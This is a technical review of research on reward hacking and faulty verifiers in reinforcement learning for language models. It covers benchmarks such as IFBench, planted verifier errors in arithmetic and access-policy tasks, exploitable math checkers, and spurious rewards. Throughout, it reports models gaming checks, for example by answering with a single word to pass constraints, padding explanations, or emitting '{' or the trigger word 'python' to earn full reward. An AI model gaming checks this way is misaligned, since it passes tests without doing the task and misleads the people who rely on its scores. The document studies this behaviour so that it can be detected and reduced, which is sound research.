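The drop from 82.4% to 28.9% does not prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Including ten palindromes of at least five letters in an answer, for example, is hard even for a model that understands the instruction. Tülu's results within IFBench also suggest that difficulty matters. The DPO version scored 45.3% on the counting constraints but 7.0% on the word constraints, though IFBench introduced both groups.

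The gap between the two benchmark scores was already 52 points after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu's own RLVR stage, which included constraints checked by code, then raised the IFBench score by 3.4 points and the IFEval score by 1.3. If Tülu overfit to IFEval's templates, it probably did so mainly before that stage. Fine-tuning data is a plausible source, since some developers generate it from IFEval's list of constraints.

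A crossover experiment could separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Researchers would divide a pool of constraints at random into sets A and B, train one copy of a model on each, and test both copies on both sets. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of the copy trained on set $i$ and tested on set $j$, the advantage of familiarity is

$$\frac{(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})}{2}.$$

Each bracket compares two models on the same test, so the difficulty of the test cancels out.

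Nobody seems to have run this on IFEval and IFBench, but some of Pyatkin and colleagues' smaller experiments do half of it by changing the training and keeping the test fixed. The experiments with value ranges and missing categories are good evidence that familiarity matters for at least some constraints, but we can infer little from them about how much of the 53-point gap it explains.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a full crossover. In its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model must write a document that follows an outline and meets constraints on individual sections. Some constraints concern the content, and a language model judges those. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain and another on LIFT-Train, which comes from the same generator as LIFT-Bench.

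| Qwen2.5 7B | IFBench | LIFT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 42.3% |
| Trained on IFTrain | 43.0% | 45.1% |
| Trained on LIFT-Train | 27.8% | 82.2% |

The formula above gives an average familiarity effect of about 26 points. This is probably too high for constraints alone, because the two training sets also differ in their topics, prompt layout and rewards. Goldstein and colleagues also print two validation prompts from the IFTrain run, and both contain constraints from IFBench's test list. If the training prompts contained them too, the model was trained on part of the test.

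A month before IFBench, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) reported a more optimistic result in *VERIF*. They trained models on 22,000 instructions with five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. It improved clearly on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some outside the five used in training. The exceptions were constraints on how an answer starts and ends, and constraints on its language, where the model already scored 100%.

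These results are compatible with a low score on IFBench. Peng and colleagues did not test on Pyatkin's benchmark (the "IFBench" in their paper is a different one with the same name), and the constraint types outside their five were still ordinary IFEval constraints. The models could often satisfy IFEval's constraints before training. With 64 attempts at each prompt, their success rate was over 20% higher than with one. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve the scores by making the models use an existing ability more reliably, without teaching them to do something as awkward as choosing words by syllable count.

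### Passing the check without answering

Constraint training lowered Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers responded to the request with the constraint removed, and it rated the original model's answers higher. In one example, a word problem about the price of flowers came with constraints on keywords, length and highlighting. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the problem.

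In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (October 2026) repeated the training on three small models, two of them both with and without a reasoning trace. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. When asked to explain code without using any word more than five times, one trained model answered only "config". Goldstein and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their IFTrain run, where the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. When asked for a chapter of alternate history in which no word could appear more than four times, their model wrote "China" and received full marks.

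Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. A model that starts obeying an awkward constraint could reasonably lose some quality, but the constraints alone do not explain the loss.

A very short answer automatically satisfies many constraints, including some the model has never seen, which makes the gains on unfamiliar constraints harder to interpret. "China", for example, would also pass a ban on neighbouring words with the same first letter. Yoon and colleagues found that word-level constraints showed the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, but also the largest fall in quality and much shorter answers. Some of the apparent generalisation on IFBench is therefore probably the model applying the same shortcut to new constraints.

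### Adding the request to the reward

One way developers reduce overfitting to a few constraints is to use more varied verifiers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each and has a language model write a checking program for every constraint. Variety makes it harder to succeed by memorising a few templates, but it does little to stop a model from neglecting the user's request. None of the 54 verifiers from IFTrain and IFEval checks whether the answer responds to that request, so a model can ignore it without failing any of them.

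Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a reward model, a separate model trained to score the general quality of answers. An answer that satisfied any constraint gained 1 point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The resulting model scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, close to the original 33.5%, and 86.1% on IFEval. Its IFBench score was only 30%, a loss of about three quarters of the earlier gain, though they describe its instruction following as slightly lower.

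Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF, a method that takes less compute and uses the model from before reinforcement learning to measure how natural an answer is as a reply to the request alone. The measure, $\ell$, is the supervised fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed, which is the average log-probability that the earlier model gives to the answer's tokens given only the request. Before training, that model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The two answers' $\ell$ values normally set a lower and an upper bound. During training, an answer between the bounds gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies any constraint. An answer below the lower bound keeps its ordinary reward, and one above the upper bound gets no reward.

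The upper bound is there because likelihood is easy to exploit too. When the experimenters simply added a bonus that grew with likelihood, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write long, repetitive answers. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.6 and constraint satisfaction rose by 7.7 points, compared with 18.0 points under the ordinary reward. Perhaps more than half of the ordinary gain depended on giving worse answers, although CALIF may also teach constraints less effectively. On three other benchmarks, which measure content as well as form, the CALIF models beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the models trained with the ordinary reward.

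Rewarding content directly also seems to work. Most of the reward in LIFT-Train depends on whether the answer covers what its prompt asks for, and Goldstein and colleagues saw no collapse in length when they trained on it. They saw none even with prompts in the style of IFTrain, so the content reward is the most likely reason. VERIF used a reasoning model to judge constraints on content and style, and programs to check the rest. This training raised the AlpacaEval score of Tülu's SFT version from 7.9% to 22.0%. When Peng and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded only the programs' checks, the model still improved on IFEval. But its score on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, fell from 63% to 59%, whereas the full method raised it to 72%.

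These remedies make the verifier less exact. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 305 answers. The judge wrongly accepted 45 of the 78 answers that violated their constraint. So far their models have not learned to exploit such errors in any obvious way, but the runs were short.

### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen far above the 2025 results. In December 2026, Price Per Token, which republishes data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, listed MiniMax M3 first with 82.9%, followed by Nemotron 3 Ultra with 81.4%. The average across 242 models was 50%. The gap between familiar and new constraints has also narrowed. LLM Stats, which collects published results, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, a gap of 18.5 points, compared with 53.5 for Tülu.

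The 58 constraints are no longer as unfamiliar as they were in 2025. Ai2, the institute behind both IFBench and Tülu, reports that Artificial Analysis added the benchmark to its Intelligence Index, which gives developers a reason to aim for a high score. The benchmark's items are public, and its companion training data is widely used. Yoon and colleagues trained on that data, and so did *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). There is no direct evidence that the developers of the leading models trained on the test prompts, but practice on similar constraints is enough to raise the score. A new test of generalisation would need unpublished constraints.

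A high score is also weak evidence that the model answered the request. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis counts only whether the constraint was satisfied, and current frontier models that score higher on this measure tend to give worse answers. Judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply to one request 9.3 out of 10 for quality when there was no constraint. When also told to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." IFBench counts that reply as a success, but the judges rated it 2.

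## Mistakes planted in a verifier: arithmetic and access decisions

A person or another language model has to judge whether a recipe is good, and both make mistakes. Two research groups avoided this by choosing tasks in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. They planted known errors in the verifier that supplied the training reward and scored the same outputs with an exact verifier.

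### Decimal sums with a faulty checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose a difficulty at which the models answered about 20% correctly before training and about 90% after training with an exact verifier. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new sums per step and four rollouts per sum.

They sort the outcomes by the shape of the true reward curve. In a delay, the curve is below the one from exact training at first but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to almost nothing. The table shows how the trained models did on 500 new sums.

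| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
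| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Random errors did surprisingly little harm. Qwen lost only 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers. The largest loss came from random rejections, which left OLMo 13.5 points behind its result with an exact verifier. Egashira and colleagues call this a delay, which assumes that longer training would have closed the gap.

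Systematic false negatives were fairly harmless too, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector, after which both improved at arithmetic.

When the verifier systematically accepted certain wrong answers, the models learned to produce them. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then earned a reward of 1, so training did not push the models to replace approximate answers with exact ones.

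### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

The verifier gave full reward to any output that contained the trigger word, whether that word was "Certainly" or "python". With "Certainly", the models opened with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote a short program and made up the result, since they had no way to run it. One output gave −33.054 for the sum above, where the right answer is 79.637.

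A model could have earned the same reward by adding the word "python" to a correct solution. But reinforcement learning makes whole outputs that the model already samples more likely, and this word tends to appear with code. Once the code earned full reward every time, getting the sum right added nothing to the reward.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. Let $A^*(y_i)$ be the advantage of output $y_i$ under the exact verifier, and let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain the trigger $t$. Then

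$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

A positive $C(t)$ means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct. Its exact advantage is +1.73, and that of each wrong rollout is −0.58. $C(t)$ is then +0.58 if the trigger appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in two wrong ones.

To test the idea, they ran about 60 more training runs, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the outputs before training. Four of them show the pattern:

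| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases with a positive value led to plateaus. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but it disappeared from the model's answers, and training went nearly as well as with an exact verifier.

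The difference in frequency probably explains this. In the equation that Moya and colleagues derived for the digit task, training pushes the model towards accepted errors more strongly when they make up a larger share of the accepted answers. About a fifth of the answers were correct at the start, so correct answers outnumbered the rarer phrase by more than three to one and the more common phrase by only about three to two.

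Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning because someone has to suspect the phrase already and have correct scores for a sample of outputs that contain it.

The two trigger words also had different effects on the models' ability to do arithmetic. After training with "Certainly", Qwen solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after exact training. It could still do the arithmetic, but less reliably. After training with "python", the figure was 4.0%, down from 86.2% before any training.

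### Why the error rate did not predict the outcome

Training can go worse with a verifier that makes fewer errors. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting them on only one side of the right answer. If the right answer is 100, a symmetric verifier might accept anything from 90 to 110, and a one-sided verifier anything from 100 to 110. The one-sided verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, yet training with it went worse, especially for OLMo, and could end in collapse where the symmetric one led only to a plateau. A model that is unsure of a sum is most likely to be rewarded if it aims for the middle of the accepted range, which is 100 with the symmetric verifier and 105 with the one-sided verifier.

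For any one trigger, the rate of false rewards does matter. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as with an exact verifier. They eventually got the arithmetic right nine times in ten, so solving the problems earned more reward than using the word.

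The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained for chat, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so that flaw did not harm it. Tolerance for near misses caused only a plateau in the other two models, but it made this one collapse at every setting except the smallest, 0.01%.

The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from one arithmetic task, and the verifier's errors were much simpler than those of most real verifiers.

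Using the exact verifier on every tenth step made the plateaus closer to delays, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on every second step. The trigger usually stayed in the outputs because the models learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then gave every output the same reward, so only the exact verifier's steps affected accuracy.

### Rewarding explanations of access decisions

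*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* studies verifiers that check reasons, whereas a verifier for sums has to check only one number. The researchers generated policies that allow or block requests from AI agents, such as a request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the level of authentication. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one. The model, Qwen3-4B, received the request, the policy and the decision, and explained the decision in two to four sentences.

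A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is a minimal sufficient reason if this stops being true when any feature is removed. Let $E$ be the features that the explanation cites, $M$ the collection of minimal sufficient reasons and $U$ all the features that appear in at least one of them. The exact reward combines

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|} \quad\text{and}\quad R = \max_{m \in M} \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

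into $2PR/(P+R)$, with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision word. Precision, $P$, falls when the explanation cites irrelevant features. Recall, $R$, falls when it leaves out features that are needed.

The researchers then made several degraded verifiers. One, the sufficiency verifier, scores only how far the cited features determine the decision. Once an explanation cites enough features, adding irrelevant ones doesn't lower the score. One model trained this way cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so the exact reward was 0.55, but its sufficiency score was 1.

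All the runs started from a fine-tuned model with a true reward of 0.731 on policies held out from training. After 150 steps with the exact reward, the true reward averaged 0.871 over two runs. With the sufficiency verifier, the training reward reached 0.940 on the held-out policies, but the true reward fell to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward fell to 0.639. The number of features cited in the explanations rose during training, from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became shorter, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

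Another verifier checked only the decision word. It gave no training signal in 137 of 150 steps, because every rollout in the group earned the same reward. The true reward ended at 0.714, about where it started. The paper presents this verifier as the standard design in RLVR, but the comparison is a little unfair because the prompt already stated the decision, whereas a mathematics problem does not state its answer. The same loss of signal can still occur in mathematics when problems are so easy that every rollout is correct.

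### Testing a verifier before training

The researchers propose measuring a verifier's selection error before training. This is how often the verifier gives the higher score to the worse text in pairs with different true rewards, with ties counting as half. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a verifier that scores everything too low by the same amount does no harm, but one that ranks texts in the wrong order pushes the model in the wrong direction.

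For a small invented example, suppose a policy blocks a request only when the user is an intern and has not logged in. There are three roles, three login levels and eight other features that play no part. Four explanations of a blocked request all state the decision correctly:

| Features cited (invented) | Exact reward | Sufficiency verifier | Decision-word verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and login | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
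| Role only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two irrelevant features | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

The sufficiency score here is the share of all possible ways to fill in the other features that would still lead to a block. It orders four of the six pairs correctly. It ties the first and third explanations, which counts as half an error, and puts "all ten" above "role only", which counts as a full error. Its selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The decision-word verifier ties every pair, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

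The real audit works the same way, without any model. A program fills in templates to produce explanations for 60 requests. The explanations cite known features and include faithful, partial and padded ones. The next table gives each verifier's selection errors on requests like those in training and the results of its first training run. The citation-flipping verifiers randomly changed whether each feature counted as cited.

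| Training verifier | Selection error | Average bias | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | too high | 68 of 150 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | too high | 75 of 150 | 0.692 |
| Decision word only | 0.453 | too high | 137 of 150 | 0.714 |
| Flips 5% of citations | 0.080 | too low | 0 of 150 | 0.821 |
| Flips 15% of citations | 0.192 | too low | 0 of 150 | 0.678 |
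| Flips 30% of citations | 0.351 | too low | 0 of 150 | 0.641 |
| One policy rule missing | 0.066 | too low | 16 of 150 | 0.875 |
| Language model identifies citations | 0.090 | too low | 26 of 150 | 0.865 |

The verifier with a missing rule gave wrong scores but ranked most explanations correctly. Its training reward ended at 0.619, far below the true reward, yet the model learned as much as it did with the exact verifier.

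Selection error alone does not rank the damage correctly, since the decision-word verifier has the highest error but not the lowest final reward. The researchers therefore multiply the selection error $s$ by $u$, the share of steps with any training signal, which they say a short pilot run can estimate. Damage is the true reward after exact training minus the true reward after training with the degraded verifier. They fitted

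$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the decision-word verifier it gives 0.071, less than half the actual 0.158. The close fit for sufficiency is not a successful prediction, because the researchers chose the formula's constants after seeing these runs.

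They tested the predictions by rewriting the training program in a different framework and repeating the experiment under eight configurations, some of which used a second base model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was more than twice its standard error in seven. The verifier's scores were too high by a similar amount throughout, and the models again cited more features. Verifiers that scored too high still did more harm for a given amount of selection error.

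The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original sufficiency runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. For the first new configuration, the formula predicted 0.311 and the result was 0.084. The researchers varied the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision, but neither explained the gap. The harm from flipping 15% of the citations also shrank, from about 0.2 to less than 0.02. The audit therefore seems useful for finding verifiers that reward padding, but not for predicting how much harm the padding will do.

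The audit gave similar results on 14 real access policies, with a selection error of 0.488 for the decision-word verifier. Training on these policies caused no clear damage with any verifier, probably because the task was too easy. The untrained model already scored 0.759, and even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

An audit can also detect only the flaws that its test texts trigger. If none of the texts in an audit of the arithmetic verifier contained "python", the selection error would be zero. An audit with fixed test texts would also give the same result for a model that never writes "python" as for one that often does.

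### Checkers for real mathematics

The errors in these two experiments are artificial, but common mathematics verifiers make similar ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared verifiers on 8,000 model answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference judgements, which agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

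Three popular rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the right ones on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. Such rules typically fail when a right answer uses a different unit, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", or an equivalent formula that they cannot simplify. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated.

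To recover some of these answers, Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck everything that a rule-based checker rejected. Qwen2.5-7B reached an average of 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with both checkers, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone, and more training did not close the gap.

That seems to contradict the arithmetic experiment, where systematic false negatives caused only delays, probably because those models could avoid rejection by changing the format or language of their answers. If a checker cannot parse any correct form of an answer, the model has no accepted form to switch to and learns nothing from that problem. Egashira and colleagues mention this exception.

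Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small language model to be a better verifier. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training iterations with this verifier, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's score for the answers of the model being trained dropped. That model had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the result for the rules alone.

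The fixed test had missed this weakness because its answers came from models that were trying to solve the problems, and such models rarely answer with "{". In a second test with deliberately deceptive answers, empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned verifier 29.5% of the time. They fooled the original version 23.6% of the time, although no exploitation appeared when that version supplied the reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw, but the same model found it in the fine-tuned verifier, where it was only slightly more common, so chance may have played a part.

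The verifier xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing reasoning first, did much better. The main types of deceptive answer fooled it at most 1.1% of the time, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this kind because they produce no intermediate reasoning for a deceptive answer to steer. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence from training runs comes from only one such verifier, which was also trained differently from the others.

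*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), a more recent audit, shows that many false negatives have trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop or changing a fraction to a decimal, so any rejection was certainly an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on about half of the rewritten answers. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

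Models could probably learn to avoid a trailing full stop, as they learned to avoid the formula marker in the sums. A checker that accepted numerical answers within 0.01% of the key had a more worrying flaw. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. Egashira and colleagues planted the same kind of tolerance, and their smallest setting was also 0.01%. Xin did not train any models, so the audit does not show whether a model would learn to exploit this flaw. The rewrites also provide little evidence of how often models produce these forms themselves.

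### When a noisy verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) concluded in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that verifier errors matter much less. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, and reversed every test result for a random share of the groups of rollouts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final reward under the correct tests was within 1 point of the reward from training without noise. With 30%, it was within about 2 points, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

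Random errors scale the average signal by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which is why so much of this noise is tolerable. Reversing whole groups with probability $p$ makes both error rates equal to $p$, so the average signal keeps $1-2p$ of its normal strength, which is 60% when $p$ is 20% and zero when $p$ is 50%. The calculation leaves out penalties for badly formatted answers and limits on large updates during training.

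It also relies on the errors being random. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no way of writing the code could reliably provoke one. They acknowledge that this does not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. Most flaws in real checkers are persistent. For instance, a test suite with a missing case will accept the same wrong patch every time.

It may also matter whether random noise affects individual rollouts or whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results at a rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.863 for individual rollouts and 0.883 for whole groups, compared with 0.884 without noise. This comparison rests on only a few runs. Noise can also do more damage when the training procedure is unstable. In an early version of the access-policy experiment, which put no limit on the size of updates, flipping 15% of the citations reduced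 the true reward to 0.083.

Plesner and colleagues also tried a more realistic source of error, in which a language model predicted whether the code would pass each test. The best reward under the correct tests was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when training used the tests themselves. The model started at 0.487, so even the weaker judge helped. A judge's mistakes depend on the code it is given, so the model in training may be able to learn to cause them. The two judges differ in both how often they err and what they get wrong, and each result comes from a single run, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

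Persistent errors are not always exploitable, however. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted any answer within a certain length range. Most of these ranges were hard for the models to hit, and the false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, with training delayed at most. Results were worst for ranges around 300 tokens, close to the length the models settled at when trained with an exact verifier.

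## Mathematics gains under random or wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifier that rewarded answers at random, with a 50% chance for each. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The random rewards should have taught the model no mathematics, because random errors at that rate cancel the average training signal.

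### Five rewards and three model families

Shao and colleagues used GRPO throughout and varied the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra pretraining on mathematics, started at 49.4%. The table shows its gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 points |
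| Wrong answer | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 points |

Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards.

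Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding wrong answers can work. Many wrong answers are close to the right ones and come from largely sound reasoning, and the model still has to state its answer in a form the checker can read. Neither reason applies to random rewards, which don't depend on what the model writes.

### A habit of writing Python

Before this training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. Shao and colleagues conclude that training amplified a useful habit from pretraining, which Llama and OLMo2-7B lacked.

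Their breakdown of the results only partly supports this. After 150 training steps with random rewards, the model answered 78 more of the 500 questions correctly, and 64 of that increase came from questions where it switched from plain language to code. But accuracy rose slightly more on the 33 questions where it used plain language both before and after training (48.5 points) than on the questions where it switched (45.1 points).

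Shao and colleagues also induced the habit directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding every output that contained the word "python" helped Qwen2.5-Math at least as much as the prompt did. In the experiment with decimal sums, that reward destroyed the models' arithmetic. The results probably differ because Qwen2.5-Math was right more often when it used code, which would give the word a positive conditional advantage.

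In another test, outputs containing Python received no reward. Format rewards then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. Rewards for wrong answers still produced their full gain on MATH-500, but their gains on harder benchmarks shrank. Rewards for wrong answers must therefore encourage something besides code, and Shao and colleagues suggest that this includes less repetitive writing.

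### How a coin toss could favour common habits

A random reward gives every rollout an expected advantage of zero, so it does not favour any answer on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the mathematics gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a round of updates can change a token's probability.

Let $r$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. When $r$ is above 1.2, a positive advantage has no effect, but a negative one still pushes the token down. When $r$ is below 0.8, only a positive advantage has an effect, pushing the token back up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a token with an old probability of 0.85 can never exceed the upper limit, because its new probability would have to be above 1.02. Clipping can therefore only push it up on average. A token that starts at 0.5 can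 receive both the upward and the downward correction.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. Individual runs improved or got worse by chance, so a single run with random rewards is weak evidence.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that this effect is too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains. Gupta and Joshi note that these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and they consider the question open.

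### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler reason for the difference between Qwen and Llama. Qwen's pretraining data may have contained the test problems and their solutions, which is called contamination. To test this, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
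|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The MATH-500 result is hard to explain without contamination. From the same fragments, Qwen also gave the right final answer 53.6% of the time, more than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues recorded for complete problems. The two groups prompted the model differently, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brings the model back to the score it reaches without the template.

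However, contamination does not prove that recall produced the gains. Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not do by repeating a stored answer. It may instead have learned the method from the published solutions.

To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions from random numbers, then trained the model on 700 and tested it on 300. The answers were long decimals that the model could rarely match exactly, so the correct reward depended on how close it came. With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step expressions, and these faded on 10-step expressions. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, made performance collapse.

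Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from contamination rather than Qwen's mathematical strength. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it also changed the training problems and the kind of mathematics. If random rewards amplify an existing habit, they will do little on a task where that habit does not help.

A better experiment would keep the usual training problems and test on new problems similar to the old ones. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME come close to this. Random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The smaller gains on the newer test favour contamination as the explanation, but each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

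A higher MATH-500 score therefore shows only that the trained model answers more of those problems correctly with that prompt. The cause could be better formatting, recall, an existing habit or better reasoning. A second run with random rewards is a useful control. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did, and only those 7.7 points clearly depend on the reward carrying information about the answer. Testing other model families also helps. Shao and colleagues tried two published training methods, one of which uses a single training problem, and both worked well on Qwen models but often brought no gain on other models.

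### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues argue that spurious rewards activate Qwen's recall of memorised answers, which the model uses only sometimes before this training. They concentrate on questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards, and they treat these questions as leaked.

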